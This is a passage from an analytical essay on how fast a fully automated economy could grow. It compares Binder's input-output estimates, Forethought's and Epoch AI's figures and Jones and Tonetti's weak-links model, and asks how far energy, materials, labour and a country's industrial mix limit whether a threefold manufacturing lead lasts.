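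The von Neumann rate is the fastest an economy can grow with a given set of production methods. A real economy would grow more slowly because people consume part of its output. The method also assumes that doubling output requires doubling every input, so it leaves out economies of scale and shortages of suitable land. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy that makes every component it needs, which is far from true today.

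The dollar figures also combine different products, since each of the 398 industries makes many. Coarser tables tend to give lower rates because they average fast-reproducing industries with slow ones. When Binder used tables with only 45 industries, the American free-labour rate was 0.54 instead of 0.61.

For anyone who expects AI to improve technology, the same figure is a lower bound, because better machines would raise the maximum growth rate. This is why Binder calls the estimate conservative even though it leaves out all consumption.

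Every version of the calculation assumes full automation and works out what would then be physically possible, so none provides a probability. In the forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which links to an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo (2026) objects that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. In Binder's view, economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but only if full automation does not happen, and input-output tables contain no information about whether it will.

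### Production methods chosen for machines

American firms chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and interest rates very high, so different methods would be profitable. Binder has since recalculated the growth rate using new combinations of methods that exist or once existed. The central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

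The best-supported change is to remove offices, payroll systems and other things that exist only because people are present. Removing office buildings saves the most, and Binder cuts the cost of vehicles and process buildings by 10%. Most of the cuts rest on yes-or-no judgements about whether a machine needs something. With wartime operation and construction as fast as today's quickest projects, they raise the growth rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months.

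Three other changes to the 2017 methods are less certain:

- Binder closes part of the gap between average and excellent plants. The best tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry make at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder counts only a third of the gap as something AI management could close, and assumes that half of the gain saves labour, which is already cheap. The effect on growth is modest.
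- Cheaper machines with shorter lives could replace durable ones. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of that machine's working life would add next to nothing. But flimsier equipment wears out faster, and foundations or power lines can't shrink much. The AI model Claude supplied the limits for each type of equipment as engineering guesses, with no measurements behind them.
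- Industries could use more labour and fewer machines, because robots and computers would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the present wage. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages. Binder has to extrapolate from these to a fall of more than 90%.

Older production methods offer separate evidence that an automated economy could operate with less capital. US input-output tables go back to 1947, and the free-labour growth rate calculated from them has more than halved over seven decades. Industry raised output per worker largely by giving each worker more machinery, which increased the capital needed per tonne of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers would therefore suit an automated economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment.

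Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for making each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across those years. An industry must adopt an old method in full, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also uses construction and legal services from 1972. The comparison is most reliable for goods measured in physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For machinery, Binder had to use inflation-adjusted sales, which may hide large changes in what the machines can do.

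| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without offices and other provisions for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus older methods for goods counted in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, plus better management, shorter-lived machines and no provisions for people | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

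The evidence is therefore reasonably good for a doubling time of seven to ten months and much weaker for four to six. If the larger country has three times as much industry but starts a year later, it stays ahead only if industry takes longer than 7.6 months to double. The two best-supported estimates fall on either side of 7.6 months.

Fixing a single bottleneck probably wouldn't make the economy grow much faster. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the capital in each industry takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. Oil and gas extraction is the slowest of the listed industries at 40 days, followed by electricity at 30 and machine tools at 29. The whole economy, without offices and before construction delays, still grows at only 1.15 a year, because every industry has to supply all the others while it reproduces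 itself. If energy were free, the rate would rise to about 1.5.

### Forethought's estimate of about one year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar answer in 2025 with much simpler arithmetic. Their first method divides the value of a factory's physical capital by the value it adds each year. For American manufacturing, the result is about two years. Compounding would shorten this to a doubling time of 17 months, before accounting for wear.

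Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Human wages make up very roughly half of production costs, and robots should cost less but not nothing. They expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think that control by very capable AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to one year or less. This last step is the most doubtful. They base it on the large differences in productivity between workers and between firms, but Binder's treatment of similar evidence yields a gain of only about a tenth.

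The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. That price is possible only if the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. For the number of robots to double in one year, new factories would also have to pay for themselves in one year, which raises the factory cost per robot tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would add further costs. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method than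 on the first.

The paper's estimate of the doubling time is tentative. The main text gives a figure on the order of one year, but the appendix concludes with "on the order of a few years". As a check, the paper notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was strong. The number of industrial robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

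The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be. Davidson and Hadshar say the first method was suggested by Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked on an earlier version of Binder's project. Both calculations also use American capital statistics. Binder's calculation is more convincing because it covers the whole supply chain, not only manufacturing.

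Davidson and Hadshar also expect a large gain before robots take over physical work. AI could direct human workers through phones or sensors and reorganise whole firms, and people who lost office jobs could move into manual work. They guess that these changes could produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. That equals 3.3 doublings, about twice as many as a threefold lead, so achieving it years before another country would matter greatly. But the guess multiplies three rough factors and does not account for whether existing machines and power plants could support so much more work.

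### Scaling up from today's robot factories

The calculations above describe an economy that already has enough robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines how quickly manufacturers could supply them if humanoid robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They do not expect this pace to last, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

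Denain and Rivière compare the world's output of each component with the number a humanoid needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical robot in their estimate needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. That is still about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Making reducers requires no clean rooms or other exotic facilities, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

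Factories are the other constraint. With unlimited money, a new robot plant would take six to nine months to build in China. It would take two years or more in most Western countries, although American firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

In the main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if the supply of reducers expands aggressively. The lower range implies that output doubles every 9 to 12 months, and the higher range every 6 to 8 months. Historical cases suggest an even faster rise, to between 10 and 30 million. For example, when the United States mobilised for the Second World War, annual growth in its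 fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

These doubling times resemble Binder's, but Denain and Rivière count the yearly output of one product, which can grow quickly by drawing steel, power and workers from a much larger economy. They also assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up later stages. If each humanoid did the work of four people by running almost continuously, a year's output of ten million would add the labour of about 40 million workers. Billions of people do physical work today, so even this expansion would leave humans doing most of the world's manual work in 2030.

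## What could slow or stop the doubling?

Industry could double in a year or less only if machines did all the work that production needs and people reinvested nearly everything. If either condition fails, a doubling could take a decade or more, and a threefold lead would again be worth many years of growth. Even very fast growth must stop when industry runs out of energy, so a smaller country has limited time to catch up.

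### Tasks that still need people

The most detailed case for slow growth comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). Their model divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. At σ = 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another at all, and at σ = 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit how much all the others can add to output.

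Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate weak links. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved it.

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share c of the economy's costs, and machines become infinitely productive at those tasks. If nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

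(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between automated and other inputs is 0.3. At the same σ, automating all cognitive work would raise output by 19% if that work accounts for a third of GDP. If σ is 0.75, it would more than triple output.

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure how much automation has contributed to growth, but official statistics do not record when machines took over each task. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each was in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combining the estimates with data on output, wages and capital, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage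 points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

These results depend on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1.

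Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, machines help people produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Growth speeds up, but people remain the bottleneck for a long time:

- If automation continues as it has in American private business, income per person grows by 2.5% a year in 2075, compared with 2% today. In 2060 it is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had not sped up.
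- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The figures have changed with each version. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and put the gain by 2060 at 19%. In that draft, growth on past trends eventually exploded even if people kept doing a shrinking set of tasks forever. In the March version, it instead levels off at 19% a year after a very long transition. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised the fast scenario's growth rate in 2040 to 13%.

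The model's population also grows by 1% a year, which adds to total output. At the slow scenario's pace in 2075, output would double about every 20 years, and a threefold lead would equal 31 years of growth. At the fast scenario's pace in 2040, output would double every five to seven years, and the same lead would equal eight to eleven years of growth.

Both simulations hold investment at 20% of output. The investment rate has little effect on growth while people are the bottleneck, because extra machines add little to output, but it has a large effect once machines can do everything. In the model, a unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With full automation and no further improvement in machines, investing 20% of output would give growth of 3% a year, and investing 80% would give 27%. The simulations therefore leave out the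 investment boom on which estimates of yearly doubling depend.

The larger dispute is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Jones considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to the weight economists give these bottlenecks.

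Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, argues that σ stops mattering once none of the weak links is human labour. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and interprets the slow scenario as placing this in the 2040s or later. Because of this difference, the blogger forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At 30%, output would double in about two and a half years, and a threefold lead would be equal to about four years of growth.

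This forecast extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, for which there is much less evidence. But history is also a weak guide, because the data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

### If one task in 20 still needs people

Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not prevent a large expansion. If one task in 20 still needs people, output can grow 20-fold before workers run short, because everyone can move into those tasks.

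Jones and Tonetti give a much lower figure. By their formula, making machines infinitely good at 95% of tasks raises output only 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. But this calculation keeps the output of the other tasks fixed, as if the people whose work machines had taken over stayed at home. An appendix to the same paper shows what happens when they move. If the number of workers per remaining task rises by a factor of f, and people are equally good at every task, output can rise by at least

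f^(1 / (1 − σ))

before labour stops further growth. With f = 20 and σ = 0, this gives Binder's 20-fold expansion. With σ = 0.3 it gives 72-fold, because plentiful machine output partly makes up for scarce human work. Binder's figure is therefore cautious, provided that "one task in 20" means one-twentieth of the tasks that people do now.

If the 5% of tasks left to people is a share of all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago, the limit is much tighter. By ChatGPT's estimates, people now do only 19% of tasks, so a fall to 5% gives each remaining task 3.8 times as many workers, not 20 times.

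| Where people are still needed | Possible growth at σ = 0 | Possible growth at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth of the tasks they do now | 20-fold (4.3 doublings) | 72-fold (6.2 doublings) |
| One-twentieth of all tasks | 3.8-fold (1.9 doublings) | 6.7-fold (2.8 doublings) |

A threefold lead equals 1.58 doublings, and every case allows more than that. A smaller country that started early enough could therefore catch up with a larger one before running short of workers, but it might not stay ahead. When human labour sets the limit, a country's maximum output depends on how many workers it has. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so after both reached their limits, China's output would be larger regardless of which country started first.

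The weak point in Binder's reply is how quickly people would have to change jobs. At yearly doubling, a 20-fold expansion takes just over four years, and by the end nearly everyone would be doing work that only one worker in 20 does today. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, which few accountants could learn to do competently at short notice, and caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night.

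The growth rate also depends on which tasks still need human workers. A shortage of electricians would slow factory construction, at least until machines could do their work, whereas too few carers need not slow the production of capital goods.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Firms might be slow to adopt capable machines, and governments might restrict their use. In a 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was justified. They left open, among other questions, how strictly governments would regulate AI and how quickly firms would automate.

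Past technologies give some reason to expect delay. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and political systems can also be weak links. Even if AI improves quickly, a firm may need years to reorganise around it.

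Those who expect faster growth reply that the incentives would be far stronger than in the past. In Forethought's 2025 research note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort of today's very rich. It would also enable new weapons, which rival states would compete to build. They accept that people could still choose not to automate everything.

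In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder compares two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that held its industry back would see it fall behind within one term of office. The pressure to keep up would disappear if the leading countries agreed to slow down together, and it would be weak in the early years, before any country had shown that such growth was possible.

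Regulation that only delays construction would slow growth less than one might expect. In Binder's one-capital model of construction delays, if industry would grow at 0.79 a year without delays (the wartime rate with robots and computing), a five-year delay on every machine and building gives a doubling time of 2.9 years, and a ten-year delay gives 4.3 years. The average delay would have to be about 35 years to stretch the doubling time to ten years.

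A limit on how much people reinvest would have a larger effect. By the earlier figures for American manufacturing, a fully automated economy that reinvested 31% of its output would take ten years to double. This could happen without any government ban if voters and shareholders chose to consume most of the gains.

### A threefold lead when industry doubles every ten years

If industrial stock doubles every ten years, a country with a third of its rival's stock would need to begin automated growth about 16 years earlier (10 × 1.58) to draw level by the time the rival began. It would need a longer head start if the rival's stock grew in the meantime.

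With growth this slow, the larger country's ordinary growth is no longer negligible. If the larger country kept growing at 3% a year while it waited, the smaller one would need a head start of 28 years. If both countries began together and the smaller grew 50% faster, it would need about 32 years to catch up.

The larger manufacturing base is therefore much safer if growth is slow. Its value depends on how likely fast growth is, so Grilo's objection that Binder's work leaves this almost entirely open is important. The maximum growth rates apply only if machines can do all the work, firms are free to use them, and people reinvest most of what they produce.

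Averaging across possible doubling times gives a misleading estimate of how much an initial lead matters. Suppose industry is equally likely to double every year or every 20 years. A threefold lead is then worth either 19 months of growth or almost 32 years. The average is about 17 years, which is wrong in both cases. A government that relied on it would overvalue its existing factories if growth was fast and undervalue them if growth was slow.

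### Metals and fuels

Automated industry would also need far more raw materials. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much harder mining would become as the economy grew to two, five and ten times its present size.

Copper is the most important constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines means mining roughly as much again. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper. As the better deposits ran out, the worst ore in use would fall to 0.37% in an economy twice as large and 0.15% in one ten times as large. Poorer ore means crushing more rock for each tonne of metal, which requires more machinery.

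| Metal | Mining capital per tonne, economy 2× as large | 5× as large | 10× as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Rare earths (limited by dysprosium) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Poorer ores would hardly slow growth over the first few doublings. Fast-growing industry consists mostly of steel, which is made from abundant iron ore, and mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for investment. Binder finds that they would lower the wartime growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.02. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, although motors and transformers would be about 30% larger. Dysprosium, which strong magnets need to withstand heat, is harder to replace.

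The estimates cover only a tenfold expansion, or 3.3 doublings. Beyond that, copper may become much more expensive. Below a concentration of roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that 500 billion went into building the capital that exists today. A fourfold expansion would require three more stocks of the same size, which would use all the recoverable oil that is left. When Binder includes the oil that people would burn for transport and heating in the meantime, a single doubling takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Cheap oil would therefore be largely gone before the second doubling was complete.

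Natural gas would last for about three doublings. Coal could support many more, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

If cheap oil ran out, industry would probably have to switch to electricity, which is possible but requires more capital. Using costs projected for 2030, Binder finds that the wartime growth rate would fall from 0.79 per year to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries. Growth would continue, but the doubling time would lengthen from 10.5 months to about 17 or 18, not counting construction delays. A country with a third of its rival's industry would then need a head start of 26 to 29 months to offset the gap, instead of 17.

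### How many doublings the Earth allows

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit industry before materials do. Past shortages of particular resources have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, improved mining or used less. They also cite the human body as proof that something as capable as a humanoid robot can consist mostly of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

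The energy limit is harder to avoid. If people generated much more energy on Earth than the planet receives from the sun, the heat would make it uninhabitable. Nuclear power would not help, since it also ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar put the room for growth in world energy use at three to four orders of magnitude, or 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If N is the number of times industry can double, then

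N = log₂(1,000) = 10 to log₂(10,000) = 13.3

Industry could probably not use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If total sunlight is 10,000 times present energy use and industry could use only 5% of it, industry could expand 500-fold, or about nine doublings. This assumes that energy use rises in step with industry. If machines came to need half as much energy for the same work, industry could double one more time.

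Davidson and Hadshar also calculate that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots if they ran on 5% of its sunlight and each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Fewer than 100,000 had been built when the two wrote, so the number could rise a billionfold, or 30 doublings. But the mines, power plants and factories that robots depend on already exist in large numbers and cannot multiply nearly as many times, so about ten doublings is a better guide for the industrial stock as a whole.

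Ten doublings would take a decade at one doubling per year and a century at one every ten years. In the slower case, the energy limit would have little bearing on today's rivalries.

### Catching up before growth stops

A limit on the number of doublings makes it harder to catch up through faster growth. Suppose A begins with R times as much industry as B and both start automated growth on the same day. Let ρ be B's growth rate divided by A's. As shown earlier, A doubles log₂(R) / (ρ − 1) times before B draws level. If A can double only N times, B catches up in time only if

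ρ − 1 ≥ log₂(R) / N

The left side is B's advantage in growth rate. If A starts with three times as much stock as B, B must grow at least 16% faster to catch up by the time A has doubled ten times. If A doubled every 12 months, B would have to double in 10.4 months or less.

| Doublings available to A (N) | R = 1.6 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (20-fold, if one task in 20 needs people) | 16% | 37% | 46% |
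| 9 (energy, using 5% of sunlight) | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| 10 (1,000-fold) | 7% | 16% | 20% |
| 13.3 (10,000-fold) | 5% | 12% | 15% |

The measure of the initial lead matters more here than the exact energy limit. China's lead is 60% by value added at market prices, and overcoming it requires less than half the growth advantage needed to overcome a threefold lead.

A head start reduces the growth-rate advantage B needs to catch up with A. If B completes one doubling before A starts, the gap shrinks from 1.58 doublings to 0.58. B then needs to grow 6% faster than A to catch up within A's next ten doublings.

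Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow gradually as energy and materials become scarce. The required advantage stays the same as long as scarcity slows both countries in the same proportion, because the formula depends on the number of doublings and not on how long they take.

### Territory and unclaimed resources

If each country has its own limit, A's lead can disappear even when B never grows faster. Suppose each country can use only the sunlight that falls on its own territory. China and the United States have roughly the same land area, so their industries could eventually reach about the same size. With yearly doubling, a country that began with three times as much industry would reach its limit 19 months before the other. The country with less industry would keep growing during those months and catch up.

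Final shares would then depend on territory and on how well each country used it. Russia, Canada, Brazil and Australia could support much more industry than they have today, while Japan and Germany could support a smaller share of the world's total.

However, countries might also build outside their own territory, on land abroad or on the high seas. The limit on heat is also global, so one country's energy use would reduce what others could safely use. If countries agreed to divide the safe total, each would probably use its existing industry and military strength to bargain for a larger share. A country that was ahead when growth slowed could make its lead last this way.

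A country could also make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Davidson estimates that capturing all the sun's energy could increase output by a factor of about a billion, if raw materials were not a constraint. That is 30 doublings beyond the ten or so available on Earth.

If both countries could keep expanding into space, B would have much longer to catch up. With 40 doublings available instead of ten, it could overcome a threefold lead by growing only 4% faster. This works only if A has not already claimed the resources B would need.

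The outcome depends on how countries divide the resources of space. If each claims a share in proportion to its output at the time, and country A produces three times as much as country B, A permanently gets 75% and B gets 25%. On Earth, with equal territory, each would have ended up with half. If B had overtaken A before expansion into space began, B would get the larger share.

Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim a share of the solar system's resources much larger than its share of world output. Being first might bring advantages that let a country with 60% of world output take more than 90% of those resources. Other countries would have strong reasons to prevent this, since they could expect the winner to dominate them later. They might be less willing to fight if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states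 to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it does not prevent a country from building there first.

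## Which parts of existing industry matter when automation begins?

A country's industrial stock compounds only through the part that can make more capital goods. Steelworks and machine-tool factories make goods used to build more factories, but breweries do not. Two countries with equally large industries can therefore start automated growth from very different positions.

### The part of industry that compounds

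Suppose countries A and B each have 100 units of industrial stock. In A, 20 units make capital goods, and in B only 10 do. Once automated growth begins, both countries double their capital-goods stock every year and leave the rest as it is.

| Years | A: capital goods industries | A: total stock | B: capital goods industries | B: total stock | Ratio of totals (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
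| 2 | 80 | 160 | 40 | 130 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 320 | 400 | 160 | 250 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1,360 | 640 | 730 | 1.86 |

A and B start with equal total stock, but A has twice as much in capital goods industries, the part that compounds, so it leads by one doubling. The ratio of their total stocks approaches two as these industries come to dominate both economies. The relevant stock ratio R for a long race is therefore the ratio between their capital goods industries. If A had three times B's total stock, but with half as large a share of it in capital goods, R would be 1.5, a lead of 0.58 doublings.

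The American economy has little of what it would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares its present output with the mix of output at which it would grow fastest:

| Industry | Increase in share | Share in the fastest-growing mix | Share of output today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16× | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11× | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4× | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Electronics | 5.8× | 6.4% | 1.1% |
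| Construction | 4.1× | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4× | 6.2% | 1.8% |

These six industries produce about a tenth of American output today and would produce more than 60% of output in the fastest-growing economy. These shares are rough, because they are in current dollars and prices would change a great deal.

Binder points out in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that yearly doubling is an estimate for an industrial stock built for growth, which no country has.

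China is probably closer to it than the United States. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), equipment makers account for 36.8% of the value added of the country's larger industrial firms, and industry accounts for about 30% of GDP, so equipment is roughly a tenth of the Chinese economy. In the United States, machinery, vehicles, electronics and fabricated metals together make up 5% of output. The categories do not match exactly, and much Chinese equipment consists of phones and other consumer electronics. Still, the difference suggests that China's lead in the industries that compound is larger than its lead in GDP or total manufacturing.

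### How an automated sector grows out of the old economy

At first the automated sector would be tiny and would get almost everything it needed from the old economy. Binder uses a simple model to work out how much the size of this initial support matters. Investors divert a fraction f of the old economy's yearly output, Y, to the automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at rate g by itself, and the old economy adds a constant stream on top:

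dK/dt = gK + fY

If the automated sector starts from nothing and Y stays the same, its capital after t years is

K = (fY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let κ (kappa) be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which requires K = κY. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × κ / f)

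Binder treats 13%, the share of GDP that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, as a rough upper limit for f in the United States. Most of the rest of GDP consists of consumer goods and services that robots building factories could not use. A growth rate of 0.6 a year and a κ of 3 roughly reproduce the earlier doubling times of about five years at an f of 13% and twelve years at 0.1%. The table uses these values to show the effect of making the seed three times larger.

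| Share of output diverted (f) | Years until total output doubles | Years with three times the share | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 4.3% | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 13% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Tripling the seed saves at most ln(3)/g, which is 1.8 years at this growth rate. The saving is a little smaller when the seed is already large, because the automated sector then has fewer doublings left.

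The size of the old economy, Y, does not appear in the formula. If a large and a small country divert the same share of output, both double in the same time, and the large country's automated sector stays larger by the same ratio as its old economy. But a country with a third of its rival's output can match the rival's automated sector from the first day by diverting three times the share, such as 12% against 4%. At this stage, the political will to divert a larger share can offset a threefold industrial lead, as long as the smaller country makes enough of the right goods.

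The old economy's early contributions also matter far more than its later ones, because machines that arrive early have longer to multiply. At a growth rate of 0.6, the first year's contributions account for 45% of the automated sector's eventual size, the first three years' for 83% and the first five years' for 95%. By then the sector is so large that the old factories could close with hardly any effect on its growth, though people would still want what they make.

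### Why the first doubling takes longest

The seed model assumes that investors can turn the output they divert into whatever the automated sector needs, but a country that makes few machine tools cannot suddenly buy many more of them at home. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

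Binder models the American economy as 71 industries, each with its own capital, to see how long this stage would last. At every moment, an imaginary planner chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and what to add. No industry can produce more than its plant allows, and consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. A computer then finds the quickest route to the fastest-growing mix.

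Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them compared with what growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves little output to redirect, and because power plants require a lot of capital.

| Scenario | First doubling of energy production | Second doubling |
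|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Round-the-clock operation | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Round the clock, half-year construction delay | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Round the clock, one-year delay | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |
| Round the clock, half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

Without delays, the third doubling takes 1.1 years with round-the-clock operation and 1.5 years at present hours. By then, growth is close to its maximum rate and the economy's mix has almost stopped changing.

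These figures allow an estimate of how much the wrong mix of factories delays growth. An economy that started with the right mix and ran its plants round the clock would double its energy production three times in 2.9 years. The United States, also running its plants round the clock, would need 4.9 years. The two-year difference equals about two doublings at the maximum rate, which is more than the head start from a threefold lead. At present operating hours the United States loses 3.8 years, or almost three doublings. A better mix would not remove all of the delay, because some of it comes from maintaining today's consumption. Binder modelled only the United States. China would lose time too, though probably less if its economy is closer to the right mix.

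Cutting consumption to invest more does not shorten this stage much. In Binder's model, the economy grows no faster if people reinvest 80% or 90% of output than if they reinvest about 70%, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Starting with more factories that make capital goods therefore helps during these years in a way that extra investment cannot.

Other kinds of wealth are much less useful. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder tested whether the planner could save time by tearing some of this down and reusing the parts. Even recovering an unrealistically large share would save a few months at most. Most of these buildings serve people's present needs, and those that don't are of little use for building factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars and refrigerators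 also has a negligible effect, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

Forethought's appendix seems more optimistic about existing capital. Forethought expects firms to redirect their plants to making robots, so robot numbers could grow quickly before anyone had to build new factories. By then, better technology might have made new factories cheaper. This is compatible with Binder's result because robots are a small part of the fastest-growing economy. In Binder's model, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run round the clock. Converting car plants could speed up production of the first of those robots, but it would do little to expand the electricity supply.

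Two of the model's simplifications could change the length of the first doubling. The model begins with mature automation and investors who respond at once, but real firms would need time to learn how to build things with robots, which could make the first doubling longer. However, the economy will probably have shifted partly towards automation and capital goods before machines can do everything. A country that had used those earlier years to build machine-tool plants and power stations would already have completed part of the first doubling.

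The model also keeps foreign trade at its present level, so the United States can keep importing machinery. If a rival that supplied some of those machines stopped selling them, the first doubling would take longer than estimated. Later doublings would be delayed less, because American machinery output would by then be many times larger.

### People directed by AI

Industrial output might rise a great deal before robots can replace manual workers. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to come first, because it requires advances in AI's thinking but not in robotics. AI would use data from workers' phones and sensors to advise each worker in real time, improve how whole factories run and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects.

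Their estimate of a tenfold increase in physical output is the rounded product of three factors:

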